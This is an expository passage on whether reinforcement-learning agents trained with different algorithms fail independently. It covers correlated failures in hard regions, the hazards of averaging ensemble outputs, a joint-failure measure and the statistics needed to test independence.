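The best available evidence suggests that agents trained with different algorithms don't fail independently. Lin, Meng and Zheng trained three agents on each of three tasks, using eight algorithms in all, and mapped the starting conditions in which they failed. On Cart Pole the algorithms were A2C, PPO and QR-DQN, which include both value-based and policy-gradient methods. In every task, the failures of agents trained with different algorithms clustered in the same hard regions, with some scattered elsewhere. The researchers compared the maps by eye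 and didn't count how often two agents failed in the same test. They included no evolved agents.

Using two agents can lose most of its benefit if both struggle in the same situations, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose 2% of situations are hard, and each agent fails in 45% of those and 0.1% of the rest, or about 1% overall. Even if their failures are independent within the hard situations, both agents fail in 0.02 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.4%, of all situations. That is about 40 times the rate expected if their failures were fully independent. An attacker could raise the rate further, because perturbations made for one agent often mislead agents trained with other algorithms.

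Combining two agents can also create failures that neither has alone. If one driving agent would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, averaging their steering sends the car straight into the obstacle. A majority vote avoids this but needs at least three agents. When two agents disagree, the safest response may be to hand control to a person or a simple backup rule.

Ensembles may still help, even if their members all come from the same family of algorithms. Gross and colleagues found that ensembles of networks that behaved identically on the original task could outperform single networks when conditions changed, although the members differed only in their seeds. *FinRL Contests* (2025) describes ensembles of trading agents that are made different by training them on different market data and adding a term to the objective that penalises similar policies, rather than by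 relying on the choice of algorithm.

To find out whether mixing families helps, researchers would have to run all the agents on the same situations and count joint failures. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a suitable measure for groups of language models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{P(2)}{P(1)}$$

Here $P(1)$ is the chance that one model fails, and $P(2)$ is the chance that two fail together. The measure is 0 if the models always fail together and 1 if they never do. Independent agents that fail 1% of the time would score 0.99, while the two agents that share the hard region would score about 0.6.

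The comparison also needs to include pairs of agents trained with the same algorithm but different seeds. If a DQN agent and a PPO agent fail together as often as two DQN agents with the same failure rates do, using a second algorithm gives no more protection against joint failures than using a second seed.

Independence is much easier to disprove than to confirm. If two agents each fail as rarely as the Cart Pole agent, and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 200,000 tests. A dozen joint failures in 100,000 tests would therefore disprove independence. If there were none, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 0.003%, six times the rate expected under independence.
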